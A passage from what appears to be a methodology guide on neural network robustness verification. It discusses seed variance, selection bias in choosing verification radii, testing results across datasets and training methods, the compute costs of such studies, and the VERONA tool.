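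Le and Cao also tested whether the spread between seeds is larger than the published improvements. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was significantly above the second-largest improvement, 8.5 points ($p = 0.046$), but not above the largest, 9.85 points ($p = 0.17$). They used the radius with the largest spread, 11.8 points; at the other five, it was 4.9 to 6.3 points. Choosing the radius after seeing the spreads makes a significant result more likely, so the first $p$-value is too low. Fixing the radius in advance, as in the list of networks, would avoid this.

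### Change the dataset and the training method before claiming a pattern

A pattern that holds across seeds may still depend on the dataset or the training method. Before claiming it is general, a team can repeat the measurement with the changes most likely to break it. For an MNIST result, these would include a dataset with intermediate shades, adversarial training and convolutional layers. Bosman and colleagues (2025) tested their log-normal pattern in this way and published the cases where it failed, so other researchers know not to rely on it.

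The nine networks of the CORA benchmark share one design, so comparing them could separate the effect of the dataset from that of the training method. But each network was trained only once, so the comparison can't distinguish either effect from chance variation between training runs.

The number of networks grows quickly when a study combines these designs. Two architectures, three training methods, three datasets and five seeds make 90 networks. With 100 images each and a limit of five minutes per image, verification at one radius takes up to 750 hours, which a team can spread over many machines. *VERification Of Neural Architectures (VERONA)*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, provides a Python package that runs a whole set of networks, images and radii from one script. It supports AutoAttack and several verifiers, so one experiment can collect both bounds.

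If a study still needs too much computation, testing fewer images per network usually does less harm than dropping seeds or training methods. Testing 50 images instead of 100 increases the uncertainty in each network's accuracy by about 40%, and researchers can calculate how much that matters. But they can't calculate from a single training method how different the result would be with another.
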